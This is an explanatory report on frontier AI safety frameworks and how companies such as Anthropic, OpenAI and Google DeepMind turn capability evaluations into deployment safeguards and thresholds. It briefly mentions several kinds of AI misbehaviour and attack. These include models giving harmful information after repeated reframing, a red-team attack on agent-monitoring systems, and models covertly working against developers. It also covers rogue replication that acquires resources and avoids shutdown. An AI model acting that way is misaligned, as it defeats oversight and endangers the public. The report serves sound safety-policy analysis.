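# Safety standards for frontier AI developers: how capability evaluations are turned into deployment requirements

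## What a frontier safety standard is and where the practice came from

A frontier safety standard is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for, what level of each it considers dangerous, and what protections it will have in place before anyone uses a model that reaches that level. Such a document is usually called a frontier safety framework, though companies have their own titles. Anthropic, which develops Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT, has a Preparedness Framework. The practice began in September 2023, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework and governments had started to write the idea into law.

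Companies need such a standard because a test score alone cannot determine whether to release a model. Suppose a model outscores most virologists on a written exam about laboratory technique. It might enable a malicious novice to produce a pathogen, or the novice might still fail because the hard part is manual work that no written exam covers. Even if the danger is real, the score doesn't determine the response, which could range from blocking a few kinds of question to keeping the model off the market. Reassuring scores are just as hard to interpret. Kumari (2026), in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, reports a paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, because a model may respond properly at first but give harmful information after the user has reframed the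 request enough times. It is better to decide how to interpret and act on a result before it arrives and a launch date is close.

### If the model can do this, then that must be in place

Frameworks link capability evaluations to deployment requirements by specifying which safeguards must be in place if a model has a certain capability. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea, includes an example about biological weapons. (METR, then called ARC Evals, is a research non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.) If a language model could guide a would-be terrorist through biology protocols in detail, its developer would have to make sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help from the model. The developer would also need security good enough to keep malicious actors from stealing the model's weights, the numbers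 that training produces, because a thief could run the model without the developer's restrictions.

METR attached a different consequence to each failure. A developer that cannot prevent the misuse must not deploy the model, even internally. A developer that cannot protect the weights must secure them as well as it can, and must not develop further models with such capabilities until its security is good enough. A single finding about a model's capabilities therefore leads to separate duties, and the developer writes down those duties and the consequences of failing to meet them before it knows whether the model has the capabilities.

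### The basic terms

A *threat model* describes how an AI model's capability could lead to severe harm, including who acts, what steps they take, and what results. For example, one could start with a small group with some biology training using a model to fix failed steps in producing a known pathogen. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to count as a threat model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the most common threat models concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

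A *capability threshold* is the level of a dangerous capability at which a developer must add safeguards. Developers derive thresholds from threat models. Google DeepMind, for instance, analyses the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then sets its thresholds at the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause harm through those paths.

Many thresholds are based on *uplift*, which is how much more likely a person is to succeed at a harmful task, or how much faster, with the model than with the tools already available. Measured uplift therefore depends on the baseline. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI compared help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021. A company that used last year's chatbots as its baseline would probably find less uplift in the same model.

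A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk. Examples include training a model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges), monitoring, limits on who gets access, and protection of the weights. The developer publishes a *system card* with the model, reporting its test results and safeguards. This card is usually the main evidence outsiders have of how the company applied its framework.

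*Internal deployment* is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any release. A model with access to a company's code and servers could do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates three stages for this or a similar reason. In research, the company contains models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). In internal deployment, it tests their alignment (whether they act as their developer intends) and monitors their behaviour closely. In external deployment, it has to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale.

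### The 2023 proposal

METR defined a responsible scaling policy by two things: the level of AI capability that a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and the conditions under which further deployment or scaling would be too dangerous until those protections improve. A good policy, in its view, had five components:

- *Limits*: the specific observations that would indicate that it is, or might well be, unsafe to continue scaling.
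- *Protections*: the parts of the developer's current safeguards that it needs in order to contain catastrophic risks.
- *Evaluation*: the procedures for catching early warning signs promptly.
- *Response*: whether the developer is prepared to pause if capabilities pass the limits and protections cannot catch up quickly, and how it would treat the dangerous models it already has.
- *Accountability*: how others can verify that the developer keeps its commitments, how third parties can criticise the policy, and what prevents rushed or opaque changes to it.

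The argument for this design was partly political. Some people thought AI could be extremely dangerous and wanted a moratorium, while others thought it far too early to worry. Under a conditional commitment, development halts if dangerous capabilities appear and continues otherwise, so the two camps can agree on the rule while disagreeing about what the tests will find. METR noted that this argument holds only if the evaluations are accurate enough. It conceded that the science was very new and that nobody could be sure of building tests that reliably catch early warnings without constant false alarms. If the tests miss a danger, development continues as the sceptics wanted, and the commitment gives no protection to those who were worried.

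METR also worried that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones moved ahead. It therefore proposed an exception under which a developer might continue scaling in some scenarios if it judged the risks from its rivals unacceptably high and had exhausted other remedies, such as pressing for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was invoking the exception and that its scaling was no longer safe. Later events support this concern. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, reports that by July 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own, some of them citing their competitors' actions.

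METR expected voluntary policies to fall short of containing the risks, and saw them as practice for later rules that would require testing and restrict models where necessary. In October 2023 it edited its proposal to make this clearer, after readers worried that the proposal would seem to recommend company policies as a substitute for regulation. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) took a similar approach. It listed "responsible capability scaling" first among nine practices for AI companies, and included thresholds that companies specify in advance.

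### From the first policies to Seoul

METR hoped that more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. Leaving aside how strong the policies were, more than one developer did adopt one in that time. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, dates OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) to late 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework.

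The practice spread beyond these three through the AI Seoul Summit, which the UK and South Korea hosted in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, the French developer Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the signatories also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

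METR's proposal started from capabilities, whereas the Seoul commitments start from risks. According to the full text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in the AI policy archive AGORA, the signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to proceed only if the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards working, would stay below them. They could define those thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the context of deployment or other factors, as long as it was possible to assess whether a model had breached them. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing their models and frameworks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that outsiders take no part. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report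 on AI safety, welcomed the commitments in the government's press release but added that regulation would have to accompany them.

### How many companies have a framework, and what is in them

Four more companies have joined since Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. Twelve of them had published a framework by December 2025. According to the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The second update of the International AI Safety Report, which MLex summarised in *More companies publishing frontier AI safety frameworks, report shows* (2025), found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled during 2025.

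METR's December 2025 comparison covers nine elements across the twelve policies:

| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
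| Full elicitation of capabilities in tests | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
| Accountability | 12 | none |
| Procedure for updates | 12 | none |

Every company promises safeguards, some form of accountability and a way to update its policy. Fewer promise anything that could stop a product, and only six policies contain all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42. The row on elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance in a test, deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a company can have strict thresholds and never trigger them if its tests are weak.

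The comparison records whether each element is present but doesn't assess its quality. METR is also a participant, since it proposed the practice, offers companies help with their policies and reviews some of their safety reports. The Future of Life Institute, which does grade quality, gave no company more than a B- for its framework in July 2026. It complained that even the fuller frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. It also found no published framework at DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai had signed at Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, and was more than a year past the deadline.

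Any such comparison goes out of date quickly. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the ninth version since 2023 and the fifth in 2026. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### Who does what

Inside the company, an evaluation team designs the tests, runs them and reports the results, and others decide how to respond. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, but the company's leadership can override it. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove that power. The institute also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

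Third-party evaluators are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. Their work varies. METR's list of its 2026 reviews includes written assessments of Anthropic's risk reports and an exercise in which a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026), OpenAI signed agreements in November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, some of whose staff will work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

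Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models and advise on thresholds. At Seoul the companies agreed to take input from these institutes on where risks become unmanageable, but the companies still set the thresholds.

According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), companies covered by California's SB 53 design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims. New York and Illinois have similar laws. Because companies write their own frameworks, the quality of each framework still depends heavily on the company.

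### The order of the work

A developer begins by identifying risks and turning its threat models into capability thresholds, which raises the question of who should help set them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also puts risk identification first. The evaluation team then designs and runs tests for those thresholds, and someone has to judge the results, which often don't show clearly whether the model has reached one. If it has, or the developer cannot rule it out, the developer chooses safeguards and tests whether they withstand attempts to get round them. It then decides whether to release the model and records its reasons. The framework applies during internal use before that decision and continues to apply after release, when users find new uses for the model and better tools become available. Outside evaluators can check any of these steps if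 the company gives them enough access. Developers also revise their frameworks, sometimes to drop a promise, and legislators have begun to make parts of them compulsory.

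## Setting the capability thresholds

To set a capability threshold, a developer picks a harm it wants to prevent, works out how someone could cause it, and asks what a model would have to be able to do to make that much easier. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish thresholds of this kind. The thresholds differ a good deal because each step involves choices that no experiment can settle.

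### From a harm to a capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for a capability only if there is a plausible path from it to severe harm, OpenAI can measure it, existing tools (such as those available in 2021) could not already produce the same result, and the damage would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Because of the measurement requirement, a danger that nobody can yet test for gets no threshold, however bad it is. OpenAI keeps a separate list of capabilities that need more research, which includes help with nuclear and radiological weapons.

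Other developers group and cover risks differently. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) groups nuclear and radiological weapons with chemical and biological ones. It also has an exploratory level for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, through rules on model behaviour and limits on political campaigning, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

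The next step is to write the threat model, and Anthropic's early experience is a good argument for doing this before setting the threshold. The first version of the company's policy had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded this to a checkpoint that prompts further testing. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had wanted some threshold in place until it understood the threats better, but later concluded that the capabilities it had chosen did not require stronger safeguards.

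After building a threat model, the developer looks for the step where an AI model would most increase the chance of a successful attack. In an invented example, a small group planning a biological attack has a 50% chance of obtaining its materials, a 40% chance of escaping detection, a 1% chance of producing a working agent and a 5% chance of delivering it as planned. If each figure assumes that the other steps succeed, the group's overall chance is the product of the four, or one in 10,000. An AI model that guaranteed the group its materials would double that chance, while one that guaranteed production would multiply it by 100.

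Production is therefore the obstacle to worry about, provided that a model can help with it. A chatbot might change a lot if the group fails because nobody can work out why an experiment went wrong, but it may not change much if the group lacks manual laboratory skill. Anthropic likewise identifies scarce human expertise as "the primary barrier" to developing novel weapons, and sets its threshold at the point where a model could replace that expertise.

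Finally, the developer describes the capability that would remove the obstacle. In the invented case, it might write that the model can guide someone with a biology degree through production, including working out why a step has failed. It could set a test score as the threshold instead, but the three companies mostly don't. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance. It said that such tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and that its most accurate tests changed too often. Under this more flexible approach, someone has to judge whether a set of scores shows that the model has the capability.

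### The current thresholds of three companies

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, effective 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's are in version 3.1 of its framework, dated 17 April 2026. OpenAI's are in version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI is now rewriting that document because its models are approaching or reaching the framework's highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

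OpenAI has two levels in each area. *High* capability could amplify existing paths to severe harm, and *Critical* capability could open up new ones. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds *Critical Capability Levels*. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Its system cards call them *CB-1*, which covers non-novel weapons, and *CB-2*, which covers novel ones.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
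|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons, known types | CB-1: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain, and use, weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats | Uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
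| Biological and chemical weapons, new types | CB-2: can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require | Critical: enables an expert to develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention | No separate level |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" on its own, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" for additional expected harm at severe scale |
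| Automated AI research | Could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress runs at double speed | High: like giving each researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant". Critical: a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or a new model generation in a fifth of the time | Acceleration: progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Automation: can do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at comparable cost |

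The companies agree most closely about known biological and chemical weapons, where all three worry about people with modest skills or resources. They differ more on capabilities beyond that level. If a model could run laboratory equipment and produce a known, regulated pathogen with no human involved, OpenAI would class it as Critical, its highest level, while Anthropic would presumably class it under CB-1 because the pathogen isn't new. Google DeepMind has also added a Tracked Capability Level, below its critical one, for uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm".

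Anthropic's current policy has no cybersecurity threshold, while a model can reach OpenAI's Critical level in either of two ways. One is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. The other is to find and exploit zero-days, which are flaws that a system's defenders don't yet know about. The zero-day wording is unusually demanding because the exploits have to be "of all severity levels". OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the September 2026 announcement that its Astra model had met this threshold, paraphrases that wording more loosely. It says that, with the right tools, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The paraphrase leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical" before "systems". This may just be plain writing for a general audience, but the paraphrase alone doesn't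 show whether Astra met the threshold as written, or in which of the two ways.

Anthropic and OpenAI set numerical thresholds for AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the speed of progress, so that two years' progress happens in one. In Anthropic's example, if extra computing power and better algorithms normally combine to give a ninefold improvement in a year, double speed would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). OpenAI's threshold is five times the 2024 speed. A step such as the one from its o1 model to its o3 model would have to take a fifth of the time, about four weeks, and the company would have to be able to keep up that pace for several months. A tripling of speed could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's.

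### The choices inside a threshold

OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is a useful example because OpenAI states most of the choices behind it. A model crosses the threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Changing any part of this definition changes which models cross the threshold.

OpenAI defines the actor in its threshold as a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes a similar actor, such as someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The actor in CB-2 is a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. Without the model's help, that team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Google DeepMind describes its actors by their resources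 instead of their skill.

A model can help one of these groups a great deal and another hardly at all. Clear explanations of standard techniques are valuable to a novice but useless to an expert who already knows them. Advice on designing a new agent could help the expert, but a novice couldn't carry it out. A developer with a threshold for only one kind of actor may therefore miss a model that is dangerous in the hands of another. The size of each group also matters, since far more people have science degrees than there are well-funded weapons teams.

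As a baseline for comparison, OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, and Anthropic, for CB-2, uses a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. All three are fixed points in the past, so small increases in risk from successive models are counted together. If a developer instead compared each new model with the previous year's, it could release five in a row that each multiplied an attacker's chances by 1.2 and call each increase small, even though together they multiplied those chances by about 2.5.

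A moving baseline also has some merit, because if a rival's model already gives everyone the same help, holding back a new one prevents little harm. Google DeepMind leaves other AI models out of the threshold and considers them later, when it decides whether the remaining risk of a release is acceptable. This seems better, because the company still has to record that its model is dangerous before it argues that the release makes no difference.

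For AI research, the companies measure against past progress, which can give a very different answer from a comparison with a world without the model. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its past pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. The tools have then doubled the pace relative to a world without them. Anthropic clarified in July 2026 that such a case would not cross its threshold, which is meant to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI systems. A steady overall pace gives less reason to expect that.

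For weapons, none of the three companies gives a figure for how much uplift meets the threshold. OpenAI uses the word "meaningful" and Anthropic uses "significantly". Google DeepMind considers the uplift large enough if it adds expected harm at a severe scale.

OpenAI sets its bar for the severity of harm at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, far below Anthropic's bar for CB-2, which is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A higher bar means a model can become more capable before any safeguard is required. Some companies also use more than one definition of catastrophic risk. Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's SB 53, in separate documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal obligations, warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

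### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Developers can also set a risk threshold, which is the largest amount or probability of harm that someone is willing to accept. For example, a developer could require that a model not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point. The Seoul commitments let companies define their limits either way, and the three companies here mostly chose capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's levels for weapons and cyberattack combine the two, since they refer to "additional expected harm", which is a quantity of risk, but they don't specify how much.

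Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), argue that companies should use both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. Risk thresholds are more principled, because people care about a capability only because of the harm it might cause. But nobody can reliably estimate the risk from a given model. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that figure to help set their capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to do with a model.

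One objection is that the probabilities are too uncertain to set thresholds this way. There have been very few serious attempts at mass-casualty biological attacks, they happen in secret, and no record covers attackers with an advanced AI model. If the inputs are guesses, the capability threshold is also a guess, and it may look more scientific than it is.

The reply is that a company has to make these guesses whether or not it writes them down. If it decides that a certain amount of help to novices is tolerable, it is already assuming something about how many people will try, how often they will succeed and how many would die. Writing the figures down lets other people dispute them. The proposal also limits the damage from bad estimates, because the company uses them to set the threshold and doesn't have to estimate the risk of catastrophe again for every launch.

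### A worked example

The invented group from earlier had a 0.01% chance of success. Suppose that 20 such groups make an attempt each year, that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, and that the most anyone will accept from a new model is 10 added expected deaths a year. (Expected deaths are the number of deaths multiplied by their probability, so 10 a year could mean a one-in-1,000 chance of an attack that kills 10,000. Who should choose this figure is a separate question.)

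The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Without the model, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is about 20 × 0.01% = 0.2%. That comes to 20 expected deaths a year.
2. Ten added deaths divided by 10,000 deaths per attack is 0.001, so the model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance.
3. Across 20 attempts, that leaves 0.005 percentage points for each.
4. The chance of success per attempt may therefore rise from 0.01% to 0.015%, an uplift of 1.5 times.

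The developer can use this limit to work out how much help the model may give at each step of the attack. If the model helps only with production, the limit allows it to raise the group's chance of success at that step from 1% to 1.5%. If it also helps with delivery, the two effects multiply. Raising the chance of success 1.25 times at each step raises the overall chance about 1.56 times, which is over the limit. A developer that tested each step separately and found only modest help could miss this.

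If there are 200 attempts a year instead of 20, the tolerated 0.1 percentage points is divided among ten times as many attempts, which leaves 0.0005 percentage points for each. The chance of success may then rise only to 0.0105%, an uplift of 1.05 times. Even with the same model and the same attitude to risk, help that was well within the limit now far exceeds it.

The general rule is short:

largest tolerable uplift = 1 + (accepted added deaths ÷ expected deaths without the model)

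| Assumptions | Expected deaths a year without the model | Largest tolerable uplift |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 1.5 times |
| 200 attempts instead of 20 | 200 | 1.05 times |
| 0.001% chance of success instead of 0.01% | 2 | 6 times |
| 1,000 deaths per attack instead of 10,000 | 2 | 6 times |

A phrase like "meaningful assistance" therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of risk. An uplift of 1.5 times adds all the risk allowed in one row of the table, ten times the risk allowed in another, and a small fraction of the risk allowed in the remaining rows. The limit on uplift is also lower when the baseline risk is higher, because the same percentage increase then causes more harm. A threshold that was right when the developer wrote it could become too lax because more people had started trying to cause harm, even if the model hadn't changed.

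The model might also prompt groups to attempt attacks. OpenAI's High level covers the frequency of attacks as well as their likelihood. If the model led ten more groups a year to try, without improving anyone's chance of success, it would add 10 × 0.01% × 10,000 = 10 expected deaths, which is the whole allowance. A threshold based on uplift per attempt would not count this increase.

This strengthens the objection considerably if the aim was to produce one number and defend it. If each of the three inputs could be wrong by a factor of three, the tolerable uplift ranges from about 1.02 times to 14.5 times, with the extremes reached when all the errors point the same way. No company could honestly present a single figure from that range as the answer. A company that wanted a lenient threshold could also get one by assuming few attempts.

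The calculation is still useful because it can show why experts disagree. Two experts may be unable to settle whether 1.5 times is "meaningful", but if they find that one assumes 20 attempts and the other 200, they can investigate that assumption. A developer could also run the calculation for a range of assumptions and set its threshold near the strict end of the results, which would give some protection against wrong guesses. These are reasons to use risk estimates when setting thresholds, but not to base the decision to release a model on a risk estimate alone.

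### Faults in the thresholds companies have written

The most common fault is vague wording. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level includes automated attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", and part of its Critical level concerns new kinds of attack on "hardened targets". Whether OpenAI must add safeguards or halt development could therefore depend partly on the word "reasonably". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 changes, singles out the cyber thresholds as a concern and criticises the framework for including almost nothing about the tests themselves. Google DeepMind's "sufficient uplift" is similarly vague, because the company has to decide what is sufficient. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary that otherwise welcomes the latest version, criticises the framework for still relying on internal judgement.

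Some vagueness is defensible, because a precise threshold based on today's threat models could turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication more or less did. But a company under pressure to launch will find it easier to argue that a model's help is not "significant" than to deny that a result of 1.7 exceeds a threshold of 1.5.

Missing baselines are harder to excuse because they are easy to fix. Anthropic specifies the AI models of 2023 as the baseline for CB-2 but gives none for CB-1, although CB-1 also depends on how much a model helps. The comparison could be with a textbook, a search engine or an older chatbot, so two careful evaluators could run the same trial with different comparison groups and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI has a dated baseline for biological weapons and for AI research, but in cybersecurity it refers only to "existing bottlenecks",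 which change as defenders and attackers adopt new tools.

Some capability levels can't be tested directly. To confirm that a model can break into many hardened critical systems in the real world, a developer would have to let it try. The developer can use replicas instead, but then somebody has to judge how closely they resemble the real systems. For chemical weapons, OpenAI prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as indicators for the whole category, so a model that was unusually good at chemistry but mediocre at biology might not stand out.

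Detecting small uplifts also takes very large trials. Suppose novices succeed at some laboratory task 10% of the time without a model. By the standard calculation, a trial needs roughly 700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.5-fold improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 58,000 in each group to detect a 1.05-fold improvement. If the true limit is anywhere near 1.05, no realistic trial could show that a model is under it. The 0.01% chance of a complete attack is too small to measure in any experiment, so the developer has to infer it from results on tasks like this one.

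Thresholds for AI research have a different problem, which is timing. Google DeepMind's acceleration level applies when a model "has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, so it is reached only after the speed-up has happened. The company can at least observe the speed-up in its own records, which it says it may use alongside tests. OpenAI acknowledges the delay by calling its fivefold speed-up a lagging indicator. It also has a leading indicator, the "superhuman research-scientist agent", but doesn't explain what such an agent would have to do better than people, or how anyone would check.

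Anthropic has tried harder than the others to define its research threshold precisely, and has had to revise it in April and July 2026. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds that would trigger less demanding safeguards. OpenAI's High level for AI research is already an earlier threshold of this kind, but it isn't obviously easier to measure, since a company would have to work out how much its researchers' output would rise if each had a good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

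## Who decides where the thresholds lie

In the invented example of the weapons group, the largest tolerable uplift was 1.5 times because someone had agreed to accept 10 added expected deaths a year. The number of groups that try, their chance of success and the deaths per attack are all facts, even if nobody knows them well, so better evidence could correct the estimates used in the calculation. But no evidence could show that 10 is the right number of deaths to accept. That depends on what people hope to gain from the model, who gets the benefits and who bears the danger.

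*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes ordinary risk management as three separate steps. An organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then estimates how likely and severe the harm is, and only then compares the estimate with the criteria. A capability threshold merges the first two steps. For example, "meaningful assistance to novices" contains both a judgement about how much risk is acceptable and an estimate of which capability produces that much risk.

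Merging the forecast of attempts with the judgment about acceptable harm makes disagreements hard to understand. Suppose two people both want to limit uplift to 1.05 times. The first expects 20 attempts a year and will accept only one added death, while the second expects 200 attempts and will accept 10 added deaths. If there turn out to be only 20 attempts a year, the second person should relax the limit to 1.5 times, but the first has no reason to change it. Anyone who knew only the threshold couldn't tell which person had set it, or whether to dispute it with evidence or a moral argument.

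The separation isn't complete. In the example, the facts are so uncertain that the tolerable uplift could be anywhere from 1.02 to 14.5 times. Choosing a point in that range means deciding how much worse it is to miss a danger than to restrict a harmless model, which is again a question of value. The method Koessler and colleagues recommend at least sets out the two judgements separately, but it doesn't specify who should make each of them.

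### The developer decides alone

At present the developer usually makes both decisions, as Google DeepMind does for its Critical Capability Levels. There are good practical reasons for this, since a developer can study a model before outsiders see it and can correct a bad threshold in weeks. METR, which proposed policies of this kind, suggested in 2023 that regulators could later adopt the companies' practices and hire the people who had run them. But it also expected outsiders to seek higher safety standards than developers had imposed on themselves, so it did not expect the companies' own thresholds to be final.

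*Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), an early critique, found no rigorous justification for the specific quantitative thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's policy. It also called for a way to hold a developer accountable if it wrongly classified a dangerous model as safe. The three largest developers' weapons thresholds now contain no figure for uplift, so developers have less to justify, but critics also have less to dispute.

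A deeper objection is that a developer may accept a risk that other people would refuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026). That is a guess about AI as a whole rather than any one model, and he doesn't treat it as fixed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that nobody can reduce the risks to zero but that the right choices can make them "very small", and that stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable. Someone who agrees with him could still want a say in deciding what counts as very small.

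### The developer asks specialists

OpenAI's governance framework has a section on input from external experts. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, outside specialists and evaluators test the company's safeguards and advise its internal safety groups. METR has also continued to help AI companies develop their policies (METR, 2025).

Advice from specialists can improve the technical estimate a lot. A biosecurity specialist might tell a company that its threat model focuses on obtaining materials when most groups would fail at production, and the company would then move the threshold to a different capability. A cybersecurity specialist would know which defences an attacker could already get past with cheap tools.

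But the company chooses the specialists, frames the question and can ignore the answer. At OpenAI, the leadership can overrule even its own Safety Advisory Group. The specialists' authority is also limited to technical questions. A virologist knows far more than most people about whether a novice would succeed, but her opinion about how many deaths are acceptable counts for no more than anyone else's. Some specialists want more than an advisory role. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough for biosecurity, which needs clear triggers for action before a crisis.

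### METR's levels of concern

An evaluator can also publish its own thresholds and explain its reasons. METR focuses on two capabilities that it considers precursors to AI systems taking control from people. The first is making AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be without AI, or causing a comparably rapid acceleration in some other way. The second is *rogue replication*, the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of people, and to avoid shutdown.

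METR used these concerns in its August 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that modest further development of similar models was unlikely to lead to either. In its follow-up report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR connected the concerns to a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled humans. At a 50% success rate, GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of about 2 hours 40 minutes, with a confidence interval from 75 minutes to almost 6 hours.

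METR then estimated how far OpenAI might get in the following six months. It simulated a range of plausible growth rates, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was already using better models internally, and took a value near the top of the results, a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most other reasonable methods would give less than 20 hours, and judged even 20 hours too low for either danger.

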